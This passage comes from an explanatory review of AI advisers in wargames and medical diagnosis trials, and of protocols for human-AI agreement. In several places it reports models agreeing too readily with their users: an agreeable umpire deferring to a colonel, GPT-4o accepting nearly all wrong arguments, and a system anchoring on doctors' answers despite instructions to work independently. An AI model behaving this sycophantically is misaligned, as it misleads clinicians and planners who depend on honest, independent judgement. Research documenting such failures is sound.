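In *War Games and the Limits of AI for Airmen* (Schneider and McSpadden, 2026), the wargame designer Jacquelyn Schneider discusses why AI models tend to escalate when the stakes are open-ended. The tendency varies a lot between models and settings. In Jensen's scenarios, Gemini recommended no escalation 58 per cent of the time, more often than any other model, but it also recommended nuclear use most often (1.9 per cent).

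The more immediate problem with a model as an adviser is that it can answer the same prompt differently from one run to the next. All five answers matched for only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. For 24 per cent, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. DeepSeek did this for 42 per cent of prompts and Gemini for 13 per cent. A staff that asks only once may not realise that the opposite advice was nearly as likely.

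Some of this variation comes from a setting called temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words. Lowering it would probably make the answers more uniform but no better founded. Asking the same question several times is more informative. If a model recommends a nuclear threat in 20 per cent of runs, asking once has a 20 per cent chance of revealing this, and asking five times has a 67 per cent chance. The staff can then examine what the different answers depend on.

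Changes to the question also affected the models' choices. The models chose nuclear options 31 per cent of the time when advising North Korea and about 10 per cent when advising the United States. This gap may reflect differences in states' nuclear policies rather than bias. Pakistan, for example, threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. The effect of adding two sentences to the question is harder to defend. One described a threat to the state's survival, and the other mentioned a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. They raised the rate of nuclear choices by about 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and 4 each for GPT and GLM.

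In an earlier study, Shrivastava and colleagues found that rewording a crisis prompt or running it again changed models' decisions. An officer who describes a situation in alarming terms may therefore unintentionally get more aggressive advice than a colleague who reports the same facts calmly.

In a smaller check, Jensen and colleagues let the models reject all the listed options and write their own. The models usually combined listed options or attached conditions to them. In 14 of 24 answers about arms control, they proposed cooperating on certain conditions instead of choosing either listed option, to cooperate or not to cooperate. A staff could discuss those conditions with a model in conversation, so the multiple-choice results may make the models look cruder than they would be as advisers. The benchmark has no human answers for comparison, and its findings apply only to the model versions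 tested.

### Rulings without a basis

A language model can judge a move in seconds, but its ruling may have no basis. A ruling that a crowd blocks a bridge for three hours could as easily have been one hour or six. Turn Zero describes AI's draft rulings as often decent, but warns that all AI output sounds right whether or not it is. Players also want to know why the enemy made a move, and they lose interest quickly if nobody can explain it.

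A language-model umpire can make its ruling easier to check by showing the calculation. For example, it might rule that a bridge will be blocked for two hours because 6,000 people must cross at 50 a minute. The staff can then dispute the rate. If an officer has measured the bridge and knows that 100 people a minute can cross, the delay falls to one hour, and everyone can see why the ruling changed.

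The Naval War College used simulations to support some of the rulings in its recent game, Global 21. The game was the largest in the college's history, with more than 700 participants, and ran 20 hours a day for nine days. A set of simulation tools called Virtual Wizard helped the umpires decide whether forces had found and tracked certain ships. But Compton and colleagues report that detailed simulations need processing time and human decisions while they run, which can reduce the time players have. If a simulation takes an hour, designers may be tempted to plan the turns around it. To deal with this, the college had a few players stay on as watch officers and make any tactical decisions the simulation required.

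In Global 21, analysts also loaded game data into an AI system called MAGE, which picked out findings related to the research questions. They kept these apart from their own findings and then compared the two, a sensible precaution against being swayed by an early suggestion. According to Compton and colleagues, such tools can have trouble identifying which player decisions matter and which developments are important in a complicated battle. If MAGE missed the moment when a player dismissed the evacuation as impossible, the report would lose one of the game's more useful results.

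A language model that tends to agree with its user could be a poor umpire or adviser. Suppose a model acting as umpire rules that a blocked bridge will cause a delay, and a colonel insists that military police will clear it in 20 minutes. A good umpire would ask how many police there are and where they are stationed. An agreeable one would shorten the delay, leaving the colonel more confident in the plan without good reason. The colonel's ability to dispute the ruling would then make the result worse, just as a captain can make it worse by entering a misheard radio report.

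None of these studies measures how often this happens in wargames. A staff could get some idea by giving an adviser the same plan twice, labelled once as the staff's own and once as the enemy's, and asking for weaknesses each time. If the adviser finds serious faults only in the enemy's version, it is probably telling the staff what it wants to hear. The staff would have to repeat the test several times because answers vary from run to run.

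### Playing against AI in 2026

Interest in these uses of AI grew quickly during 2026. The U.S. Naval War College (2026) hosted the first conference on AI in analytical wargaming in Newport, Rhode Island, on 29 and 30 September. The college reported that two of its students, Majors Jones and Sanko, had built an AI tool that helps commanders understand their possible moves and countermoves.

The Marine Corps invited people to play against an AI in online games involving drone swarms and carrier strike groups. Harper (2026), in *Military service members to square off against AI in 'Mindgame' tournament*, reports that members of the military, government civilians and defence contractors could apply. Marine Corps University scheduled the tournament to run from 1 December 2026 to 1 April 2027, so there are no results yet.

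The opponent, made by the company Strategy Robot, uses computational game theory to generate courses of action and adapt them as the game unfolds. According to the announcement, it doesn't follow a script, unlike the enemy that the Norwegian cadets faced in the SWAP trial, so it should be better at finding weaknesses in a plan. But the games take place in simulation software, which limits both sides to actions the software can represent, and an AI that plays them well might be unable to handle an evacuation order.

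After a game, players can discuss their game data with a language model to identify strengths and weaknesses and work out how to make better decisions. This could be valuable because a player who lost a carrier, for example, can ask when the loss became unavoidable and then question the answer.

The tournament can show how well people do against this opponent, and perhaps whether they improve. It is less suited to showing whether the conversations help, because all the players get the review tool and would improve with practice anyway. The Marine Corps could test this fairly easily by giving the tool to a randomly chosen half of the players for the first few rounds.

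### Teams with and without an adviser

A limited search found no experiment in which human teams played the same wargame with and without an AI adviser. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (2026), a review of experiments on people working with AI, suggests why such studies are scarce. Of the 58 team arrangements it covered, 34 paired one person with one AI, most commonly in a game where the aim was to win. Only six had more than three people working with one AI, the arrangement closest to a planning staff.

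A staff may use an adviser differently from a person working alone. One officer might accept a poor suggestion that another would challenge, or a junior officer might use the adviser's objection to raise a doubt about the commander's plan. Experiments with one person and one AI can't detect either effect.

To test an adviser, researchers would need three groups of teams to play the same scenario against the same human opponents. One group would plan without an adviser. Another would receive the model's written objections and suggestions but couldn't reply. The third could question the model, correct it and ask it to revise its advice. The researchers would build a few false assumptions into the scenario. They could then count how many of these each team found before the opponents exploited them, and how many good ideas each team dropped because of the model's objections.

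## Doctors and a language model working through a diagnosis

Medical researchers have come closer than wargamers to comparing people with and without an AI adviser. A doctor with a puzzling patient draws up a differential diagnosis, a list of possible diseases in order of likelihood, then chooses tests to narrow it down. A language model can write the same kind of list from the same notes, so the doctor and the model can criticise each other's lists. Unlike a battle plan, a past case usually has a known answer, so researchers can score the doctor alone, the model alone and the two together.

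### How the trials score an answer

Two of the trials used the same six vignettes, written summaries of real patients' histories, examinations and laboratory results. Nobody has published these cases, so the models could not have learned the answers in training. For each case, the doctor lists three possible diagnoses with the findings for and against each one, names the most likely, and suggests up to three next steps, such as further tests.

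| Part of the answer | Points |
|---|---|
| Three plausible diagnoses | 3 |
| Findings for and against each | 12 |
| Final diagnosis | 2 |
| Next steps | 2 |

A doctor who got everything right except the final diagnosis would still score 17 out of 19, or 89 per cent, so a score of 75 per cent doesn't mean that a doctor diagnosed three patients out of four correctly. The scoring also probably favours a language model, because 12 of the 19 points are for evidence and a model can list relevant findings quickly and thoroughly.

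### Free access to a chatbot

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) recruited 50 US doctors at the end of 2023. Half could use GPT-4 through ChatGPT as well as their usual references, and the other half had only the references. Each doctor had an hour to complete as many of six cases as possible. The graders did not know which group each answer came from.

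Doctors' median score was 76 per cent with the chatbot and 74 per cent without it. The estimated difference was 2 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −4 to 8, so the trial rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. GPT-4 alone, given a prompt the researchers had refined beforehand, had a median score of 92 per cent.

The doctors had access to a system that scored far higher than they did, yet gained almost nothing from it. Goh and colleagues suggest that better prompts might have helped. As the review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out, the trial didn't test why the doctors benefited so little.

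Free access to a language model has worked better elsewhere. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* reports a trial of 92 doctors in which those with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it on questions about managing a patient's care.

### Two assessments and a comparison

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, replaced free access with a set procedure. They kept the vignettes and scoring, and customised GPT-4 only by giving it detailed instructions. They assigned 70 US doctors at random to one of two procedures:

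- AI second: the doctor answers the case using the usual references, then pastes the case and the answers into the system. The system gives its own assessment, followed by a table of agreements and disagreements with comments on each diagnosis. The doctor can discuss these with the system before keeping or revising the answers.
- AI first: the doctor pastes in the case alone and reads the system's assessment before answering. The comparison table is optional.

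The trial's control scores come from the first answers of the AI-second doctors, which they wrote before seeing the system's assessment. The trial had no separate group without AI.

| | Doctors | Cases | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual references only | 43 | 146 | 75% |
| AI second | the same 43 | the same 146 | 82% |
| AI first | 27 | 108 | 85% |
| AI alone | none | 30 | 87% |

Both groups scored significantly higher with the system than the control. The difference between the two groups was not significant (p = 0.22), but the trial was designed to detect a gap of 10 points, not 3. The AI's small lead over the assisted doctors was not significant either. (The paper's abstract gives the AI 90 per cent, apparently by rounding its median of 89.5.)

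The AI-second doctors also got a second look at each case, which might have raised their scores even without advice. But the AI-first doctors scored at least as high without having written an earlier answer, so the second look probably explains little of the benefit.

The AI-second doctors improved most on the final diagnosis and next steps, which together are worth four points. Their scores on these rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. The AI-first doctors scored even higher on these items, by 8.9 percentage points (p = 0.026). In the airline experiment, seeing a suggestion early did harm when it was poor. Here the system's assessments were usually good, so seeing them early was less risky.

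### How much the structure helped

Everett and colleagues attribute the gain to their collaborative design rather than to a better model. The comparison with Goh's trial supports this, because the unaided doctors scored about the same in both trials (75 and 74 per cent), as did the AI alone (medians of 89.5 and 92 per cent). But the trials took place a year apart with different doctors. Everett and colleagues report that 32 per cent of Goh's participants were using generative AI for the first time, compared with 8 per cent of their own.

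The new procedure also changed several other things at once. Every doctor had to give the system the whole case, whereas the doctors in Goh's study could type whatever they liked and may have asked narrower questions. A member of the research team demonstrated the procedure and stayed available to help. The system answered in much the same format as the doctors' answer sheet. These changes could explain much of the gain, even if the doctors and the system had not exchanged views.

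The AI-first results support this simpler explanation, because those doctors did at least as well even though the comparison table was optional. In the AI-second group, the system failed to show the table in 10 per cent of cases. A third of that group (14 of 43) wrote nothing to the system beyond the required input, yet all 14 changed some of their answers after it responded to their reasoning.

Training doctors to use an ordinary chatbot may help just as much. A trial in Pakistan, which Akhtar (2025) registered as *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support*, gave every doctor at least ten hours of training and then tested whether access to GPT-4o helped. KAUST's talk announcement *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026) reports a gain of 27.5 percentage points from what appears to be this trial.

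Some of Everett's doctors used the conversation to correct the system. One pointed out that a patient the system had described as feverish had a temperature of only 99.6 °F (37.6 °C), and the system corrected its description of the symptoms. To find out how much such exchanges help, researchers could give every doctor the same full assessment and let only half of them discuss it with the system.

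### When the doctor's answer changes the model's

The AI-second system was instructed to analyse the case independently before considering the doctor's answers, but it often didn't. Everett and colleagues took 29 cases from each group, matched by vignette, and checked how often the system's output included everything on a doctor's initial list.

| | System had not seen the doctor's answers | System had seen them |
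|---|---|---|
| All the doctor's diagnoses included | 3% | 48% |
| All the doctor's next steps included | 24% | 52% |

This is anchoring, in which an early answer pulls later judgements towards it. The doctors had pasted in their answers along with the case, so the model had those answers in its input when it produced its "independent" assessment. A safer design would send the model the case alone and store its assessment before adding the doctor's answer.

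Without independence, agreement means much less. In an invented example, a doctor's first diagnosis is right 70 per cent of the time. An independent model lists the same disease in 90 per cent of the cases where the doctor is right and 20 per cent of those where the doctor is wrong. If the model agrees, then:

P(doctor is right) = (0.7 × 0.9) / (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2) ≈ 91%

Suppose that a model that has seen the doctor's answer repeats it in 98 per cent of cases where the doctor is right and 80 per cent of cases where the doctor is wrong. After the model agrees, the doctor's chance of being right is only about 74 per cent, hardly better than before. Doctors who give this agreement as much weight as agreement from a model that hasn't seen their answer will become overconfident. In Everett's trial, at least 96 per cent of the doctors in each group said that seeing the AI's recommendations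 had made them more confident in their lists.

Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) used simulated conversations to study how a doctor's reasoning influences a model's diagnoses in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*. They ran eight models in 21 configurations on 61 published hospital cases. When the models saw an expert's reasoning, which included the correct diagnosis, they listed that diagnosis more often, by 20.4 percentage points on average. Some of this gain came from copying. When the reasoning came from a simulated doctor who had missed the diagnosis, the models listed it less often, by 5.4 points on average. The drop was 29.8 points for GPT-4o, while Gemini 3 Pro hardly changed.

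Lopez and colleagues also had the simulated doctor argue with the model. The table shows how often a model dropped a wrong diagnosis after the doctor argued for the right one, and how often it dropped the right diagnosis after the doctor argued for a plausible wrong one.

| Model | Accepted a correct argument | Accepted a wrong argument |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 97% |
| GPT-5 without extended reasoning | 86% | 46% |
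| GPT-5 with extended reasoning | 26–28% | 6–7% |

GPT-4o accepted almost any argument, so a doctor learned almost nothing by persuading it. GPT-5 with extended reasoning was about four times as likely to accept a correct argument as a wrong one, which makes its agreement more informative. But it also rejected nearly three-quarters of the correct arguments, so a doctor who had noticed something important would usually have failed to get a better answer from it. None of these models reliably changes its proposal only when it should.

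Doctors can reduce the problem by telling the model when they are unsure. In the three models tested, adding a statement that the doctor was not confident recovered most or all of the lost accuracy without losing the benefit of expert input. For models that agree too easily, Lopez and colleagues recommend asking for the model's list before sharing the doctor's. The doctor can still write a list first, as long as the model doesn't see it.

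Asking a model the same question many times also helps. The simulated doctors who had missed the diagnosis sometimes recommended next steps that expert reviewers rated potentially fatal. On average, models repeated 32 per cent of these steps at least once in 20 runs. Keeping only the steps that appeared in most runs reduced this to 5 per cent and preserved 73 per cent of the helpful steps experts had suggested.

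### When the model's answer changes the doctor's

A language model's recommendations can anchor doctors too. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial in Pakistan, 44 doctors worked through six vignettes and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the vignettes. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically.

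Doctors given the unaltered advice scored 84.9 per cent and those given the partly altered advice scored 73.3 per cent, an adjusted difference of 14 points. If both groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, the errors lowered scores on each of the others by about 28 points. Training evidently did not protect the doctors from bad advice, although the trial can't show whether it reduced the effect of that advice.

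Citations can make wrong advice more convincing. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 doctors working in dermatology to answer multiple-choice questions. The doctors then saw the answer from an AI system called CORA, with its sources, and could change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. They corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

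In 48 decisions, the doctor was right at first and CORA was wrong. Doctors who thought none of CORA's sources supported its answer kept their own answer in 23 of 25 of these decisions. Those who thought at least one source supported it kept theirs in only 8 of 23. This is a very large gap, though the number of decisions is small. The explanations in NASA's slide-based diversion study may have had a similar effect on pilots.

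### Why the pair can do worse than the system

CORA alone did better than the doctors did with its help. Combining the counts that Chanda and colleagues published gives this breakdown of the 736 decisions:

| Doctor's first answer | CORA's answer | Decisions | Doctor right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 |
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 |

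CORA was right in 644 decisions, or 87.5 per cent. The doctors rejected its correct answer 61 times when they were wrong, and in six other decisions they abandoned a correct answer that CORA shared. They avoided 31 of its mistakes by keeping their own right answers:

644 − 61 − 6 + 31 = 608 right answers, or 82.6%

The doctors therefore added knowledge that CORA lacked, but lost more by turning down good advice. A doctor who always knew which side to believe would have been right in 692 decisions, or 94 per cent. Doing better would have required finding an answer that neither side had at first, and the last row shows that this never happened. The doctors could read CORA's sources but couldn't question it, and a conversation might have exposed some of the shared mistakes.

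*Third annual transplant AI symposium*, a conference report, describes a study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. The AI outperformed 78 per cent of them on one measure of accuracy, but its assistance did not improve their performance on average. The researchers found that the radiologists relied on it less than they should have.

Similar losses appear with a much newer model. The updated version of *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) reports an April 2026 experiment in which 101 general doctors each wrote care plans for six cases based on real requests for specialist advice. They handled two cases without AI, two with GPT-5.4 and two with any tools they chose.

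Doctors scored higher with access to AI, but still lower than many AI systems working alone. They often left out appropriate steps that GPT-5.4 had suggested. If they had added all its recommendations to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than either the doctors' plans or GPT-5.4's responses to them. When doctors used the AI, they sent an average of 1.8 messages per case, and sending more messages did not predict a better plan.

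Part of this gap may come from the scoring, which penalises omissions heavily. The automated grader often counted a step as missing if the plan only implied it. A doctor might leave routine follow-up advice out of a written plan and still give it to the patient.

Stronger models also make it harder for a doctor working with the system to outperform the system alone. The dermatology doctors saw answers from CORA running on Llama 4. When Chanda and colleagues ran CORA on GPT-5, it correctly answered 93 per cent of 2,207 questions from the same collection, counting only those for which it had found enough evidence. To improve on that, a doctor would have to recognise some of the 7 per cent it gets wrong without overruling too many of its correct answers.

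### From written cases to patients

In a real consultation, the doctor has to ask questions to find the relevant facts, which a vignette gives doctor and model at the start. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) tested an assistant that transcribed a spoken consultation, updated a list of possible diagnoses and suggested further questions. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 consultations with simulated patients. Their final lists of up to three diagnoses included the right one 74.6 per cent of the time with the assistant and 62.3 per cent without it (p = 0.01).

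The comparison somewhat favors the assistant, because the doctors had no reference materials in either condition. The assistant also depended on what the doctor asked. A doctor looking for only one disease might never get the facts that pointed to another, although the suggested questions could help.

When doctors saw the assistant's suggestions and the leading one was wrong, their first diagnosis matched it 55.8 per cent of the time. In the unassisted consultations, where the assistant ran in the background and doctors did not see its suggestions, the figure was 38.8 per cent. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). The second figure is a useful baseline for studying over-reliance, because doctors sometimes make the same mistake as the software on their own.

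Google's AMIE has questioned real patients and suggested possible diagnoses to them. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), its diagnoses and care plans were similar in overall quality to those of primary care doctors. This comparison does not measure how well AMIE and doctors work together.

The largest test of joint work with patients comes from Kenya, where 103 clinical officers, mid-level practitioners who provide much of the country's primary care, treated 9,691 patients at 16 clinics between April and July 2025. Half of the officers had an AI tool that, according to epocrates, read their notes during the visit and flagged concerns with a green, yellow or red alert. The officers decided what to do about each alert. This is a critiquing system, which neither the airline nor the Weasel experiment tested.

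Michigan Public (2026) identifies the model as GPT-4o and quotes an officer who says they would have missed a child's condition without the tool. Reviewers who didn't know which officers had the tool found that those with it wrote more complete notes, made more appropriate diagnoses and chose sounder treatment plans.

The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* reports that patients' short-term results did not clearly improve. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 per cent of patients in the group with the tool and 2.0 per cent in the group without it. After statistical adjustment, the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45 per cent lower to 8 per cent higher.

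Failure was so rare that even a useful tool could show little benefit. An earlier study of the same tool, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), estimated that the tool could prevent diagnostic errors in 22,000 visits a year and treatment errors in 29,000 at this group of clinics. Both results could be right, because many patients recover despite a mistake, and harm from a missed condition may take longer than two weeks to appear.

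## When an exchange adds more than advice

When the dermatology doctors and the CORA system both started with a wrong answer, the doctors never reached the right one. An exchange is most likely to produce an answer that neither side started with if each has a different part of the information.

### Three plans and a closed road

Suppose a planning system rates three plans for getting a supply convoy to a town, giving plan A a 0.80 chance of success, plan B 0.70 and plan C 0.60. The operator has heard that the valley road is closed and is 90 per cent sure of it, but doesn't know which plans use that road. The system's data include each plan's route but not the closure. Only plan A uses the valley road, and its chance of success drops to 0.40 if the road is closed.

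An operator who takes the system's advice chooses plan A. Given what the two sides know between them, its chance of success is:

0.9 × 0.40 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 0.44

If the operator asks which plans use the valley road and the system answers "plan A", the operator can switch to plan B. This exchange raises the chance of success by 26 percentage points.

The operator could try to allow for the closure without asking. Suppose the operator assumes that one of the three plans uses the road, that each is equally likely to be that plan, and that a closure halves a plan's chances. Each plan then loses 0.9 × 1/3 × 1/2, or 15 per cent, of its rating, and plan A still ranks first.

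| Plan | System's rating | Operator's guess without asking | Both facts combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.60 |

The operator doesn't need to be nearly as sure that the road is closed. If *c* is the probability that it is, plans A and B are equally good when 0.80 − 0.40*c* = 0.70, which gives *c* = 0.25, so even a doubtful rumour of a closure can be worth asking about.

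A better display, such as a map of the three routes, would have worked just as well, because it would have shown the operator that plan A crosses the valley. The software would not have needed any new information. But if the closure also sent traffic onto plan B's road, the operator would need the system to recalculate plan B's rating.

### When talk only costs time

On most days, the operator may have no news about the roads. Suppose the exchange takes three minutes, and each minute of delay lowers the convoy's chance of success by one percentage point. If the operator has nothing to add, the convoy still follows plan A, but its chance of success falls from 0.80 to 0.77.

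When the operator does know about the closure, the exchange leads to plan B with a chance of 0.67, compared with 0.44 for plan A without it. If *f* is the share of days on which the operator has such news, asking every time breaks even when:

0.23*f* = 0.03(1 − *f*)

This gives *f* ≈ 0.12. A system that always asks for the operator's input would do harm overall if operators had useful news on fewer than about one day in nine.

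Operators can mostly avoid this drawback by speaking up only when they have something to report. But they don't always realise that a fact matters. The officer in the river-crossing game, for example, knew the town's population but had no reason to mention it. A system that prompts operators for information at the right moments could help.

*From Assumptions to Actions* (2026) describes a small test of that idea in a simulated household. Twelve people worked with three agents: one that chose when to speak, one that sent a message before every action, and one that never spoke. They rated the first highest for usefulness, efficiency and trust. In interviews, they said constant messages disrupted their work and silence made the agent's intentions unclear. The ratings show which agent people preferred, but they are weaker evidence of which one helped them most.

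### Reaching agreement by exchanging estimates

Operators can't always put what they know into a form that software can use. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a doctor who notices how a patient reacts to touch. The doctor may not be able to enter this observation into a predictive model, but can still tell the model how likely a disease seems.

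The theory behind this kind of exchange goes back to 1976, when the economist Robert Aumann proved that two perfectly rational people who start from the same beliefs can't "agree to disagree". If each one's estimate is common knowledge (both know it, both know that the other knows it, and so on), the estimates must be equal. Aaronson later showed in *The Complexity of Agreement* that two such people can, with high probability, bring their estimates within ε of each other by exchanging on the order of 1/ε² bits. This number doesn't depend on how much each of them knows.

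Operators and software don't start from the same beliefs or reason perfectly, so Collina and colleagues designed a protocol with weaker requirements:

1. The system gives its estimate, such as a 0.80 chance that a plan will succeed.
2. The operator agrees or replies with a different estimate.
3. The system revises its estimate in light of the reply, and the two sides keep taking turns until they are within ε of each other.
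4. Both sides learn what actually happened before the next case begins.

Each side must meet a condition called conversation calibration. Its estimates must be right on average for every combination of its current estimate and the other side's last one. For example, on days when the system estimated a 0.80 chance of success and the operator then estimated 0.50, the plans should succeed half the time.

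If both sides meet this condition over enough cases, they will agree to within ε in all but a share δ of cases after at most this many rounds:

1 / (ε²δ)

Their final estimates will also be more accurate on average than the first estimate of either side.

The disputes have to end because every large disagreement improves the estimates. On the days in the example, half the plans succeed, so an estimate of 0.80 has an average squared error of 0.5 × 0.2² + 0.5 × 0.8² = 0.34. The operator's estimate of 0.50 has an error of 0.25. The reduction, 0.09, is the square of the gap between the two estimates. If more than a share δ of cases are still in dispute, each round must cut the average error across all cases by at least ε²δ. The error can't start above 1 or fall below 0, so there can be only a limited number of such rounds.

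Agreeing within 0.1 in 90 per cent of cases takes at most 1,000 rounds. No captain could spend that long on a diversion, but this is the worst case, and a real exchange might need only a few rounds. In a second version, each side names only the action it prefers, and they stop when each considers the other's choice within ε of the best. The bound is then 1/(εδ), or 100 rounds for the same numbers.

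Collina and colleagues show how to make any predictive model meet the calibration condition, but they can't do the same for a human operator, who is therefore more likely to fall short of it. An airline could at least check its dispatchers' estimates against the known outcomes of many similar cases, but a brigade staff has hardly any such cases to learn from.

### Agreeing on the wrong answer

An operator and a system can agree before they have used everything they know. *Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) gives a minimal example, which can be restated with roads. Suppose exactly one of two roads, north and south, is closed, and a plan succeeds only if its road is open. The system knows which road the plan uses but not which one is closed, so it estimates a 50 per cent chance of success. The operator knows which road is closed but not which one the plan uses,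 and also estimates 50 per cent. They agree immediately and the exchange ends, although the operator could have settled the matter by asking whether the plan uses the north road.

The exchange in the convoy example can fail in the same way if the two sides share only their preferred plans. The system proposes plan A. The operator, who has lowered the ratings of all three plans equally, still prefers plan A and accepts.

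Agreement works better when the two sides' information overlaps. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) reports that agreement puts two experts close to the truth if their information is substitutable, meaning roughly that each side's information is worth less once the other's is available. Two weather forecasts are like this. A road closure and a route map are the opposite, because each is almost useless without the other. Collina and colleagues (2025) use a related condition, which requires that whenever the pooled information would beat a constant guess, at least one side can beat it slightly alone. The road example fails this condition because neither side can beat the guess alone.

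The two sides may agree too soon even when both are confident. *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals* (2021) constructs a case in which both start with the same estimate, either 10 or 90 per cent, although their combined information would give the answer with certainty. According to *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026), the value of exchanging preferred actions also falls exponentially as the amount of communication a problem requires increases.

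The type of operator input therefore matters as much as the number of rounds. Comparing a doctor's probability with a model's can be very informative when both are based on the same scan. The convoy's operator needs to enter a fact or ask about the routes, because a score or adjustable weights can't convey that the valley road is closed.

### Two halves of a maze

In *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026) tested these ideas on pairs of language models. They used a task from *The Collaboration Gap* (2025), in which each model gets a map of the same maze with half the squares hidden. Together, the two maps show the whole maze. The models took turns sending short messages about the next move and succeeded only if they got every move right.

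With three of the four models tested, stating probabilities worked no better than naming a preferred move. Shi and colleagues then trained a small program on 100 mazes to correct the stated probabilities before passing them on. After four rounds, the success rate with corrected probabilities was at least double the rate with uncorrected ones.

Part of that gain had little to do with communication. The mazes ran from the top left to the bottom right, so the correct move was down or right 97 per cent of the time. Overruling any preference for up or left worked about as well as the full correction for GPT-5.4-nano, and slightly worse for GPT-5.

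Shi and colleagues also let two of the models pass on their full responses, including their reasoning. Success fell almost to zero, even though GPT-5.4-nano solved more than 85 per cent of the mazes when it had the whole map. The experiment shows that a longer message can be less useful than a short, well-calibrated one. No people took part, so it doesn't show how well an operator would use corrected probabilities.

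### Planning by conversation

Researchers have also built tasks in which a person and an assistant have to combine what they know. Lin, Tomlin and colleagues (2023), in *Decision-Oriented Dialogue for Human-AI Collaboration*, created three:

- Assignment: two partners match eight reviewers to eight papers, using incomplete tables of how well each reviewer suits each paper.
- Planning: an assistant with a database of places in a city helps a user choose three to visit. Only the user knows the user's preferences.
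- Mediation: an assistant helps two travellers choose flights that arrive at about the same time, without seeing their personal calendars.

In the assignment task, each partner had a 40 per cent chance of seeing any given score, so on average 48 per cent of the scores (2 × 0.4 × 0.6) were visible to only one partner. The partners could share everything, but that was slow, so they had to decide what was worth mentioning. Lin and colleagues define the goal as the value of the final decision minus a penalty for the messages, which is the same trade-off the convoy's operator faces.

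Pairs of people typically took about eight minutes and scored about 90 per cent of the maximum on the first two tasks and nearly 100 per cent on the third. Thirteen people then held 77 conversations with GPT-3 as their assistant, which were longer but led to lower scores on average. GPT-3 repeated proposals, invented flights and ignored messages, including one that ruled out Friday flights. Its questions about preferences were general, whereas a human assistant would ask about something that could change the plan.

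GPT-3 scored well below two people on the first two tasks even when it received their complete conversation and only had to make the final proposal, so poor communication wasn't the only problem. A stronger model could have closed part of the gap without communicating any better. GPT-3 is now very old, but the tasks remain useful because they score the decision itself.

In *Collaborative Gym*, Shao, Samuel and colleagues (2024) compared agents that could talk to a user with agents that worked alone. The tasks were planning a trip, writing the related work section of a research paper, and analysing a table of data. In the main test, 99 people with relevant expertise or a practical need completed 150 sessions, 50 for each task, with an agent based on GPT-4o. Participants could message the agent or edit the work directly at any time. They then compared the result with what an autonomous agent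 had produced from their original request.

| Task | Preferred the joint result | 95% interval | Satisfaction with the collaboration (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planning | 86% | 76–96% | 3.78 |
| Data analysis | 74% | 62–86% | 4.06 |
| Related work | 66% | 53–79% | 3.06 |

People clearly preferred the joint results, but the comparison favoured those results because the judges had helped produce them and the autonomous agent never learned about preferences that users left out of their original requests. A detailed form at the start might have supplied many of those preferences without any conversation. Shao and colleagues didn't test people working alone, so the win rates don't show whether the pair did better than both the person and the agent would have done separately.

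Shao and colleagues also ran the tasks with a language model playing the user and gave it hidden information about what a good result required. When the teams finished, their work was often better, but they ran out of steps more often. The table shows both effects for travel planning. Figures in the last two columns are the share of plans delivered multiplied by their average quality, so an undelivered plan counts as zero.

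| Model | Delivered, alone / with user | Quality, alone / with user | Overall, alone | Overall, with user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87% / 74% | 0.59 / 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 98% / 85% | 0.62 / 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99% / 94% | 0.58 / 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% / 71% | 0.65 / 0.71 | 0.48 | 0.50 |

By this measure, only Claude gained much from the exchange. An operator with a deadline would care about the overall figure, because even an excellent plan is useless if it is never delivered. In the sessions with real people, every team finished the task, which Shao and colleagues attribute to the users' efforts to complete it.

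Communication failed at some point in 65 per cent of the sessions with real people. Agents worked without telling the user what they were doing, or gave poor summaries afterwards. In 40 per cent of sessions, agents lost track of the situation, for instance by treating a request as if nothing had come before it. These were models from 2024, and newer ones may well make fewer such mistakes.

One of the tests isolates the effect of taking turns. Professional travel planners and data analysts used two versions of the same agent, one that made them alternate turns with it and one that let either side act at any time. In 20 comparisons per task, people preferred the second version 70 per cent of the time. The travel plans made with it scored only slightly higher, at 0.84 compared with 0.81, so being free to act at any time mostly made the work more pleasant.

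### Conversation compared with one-way advice

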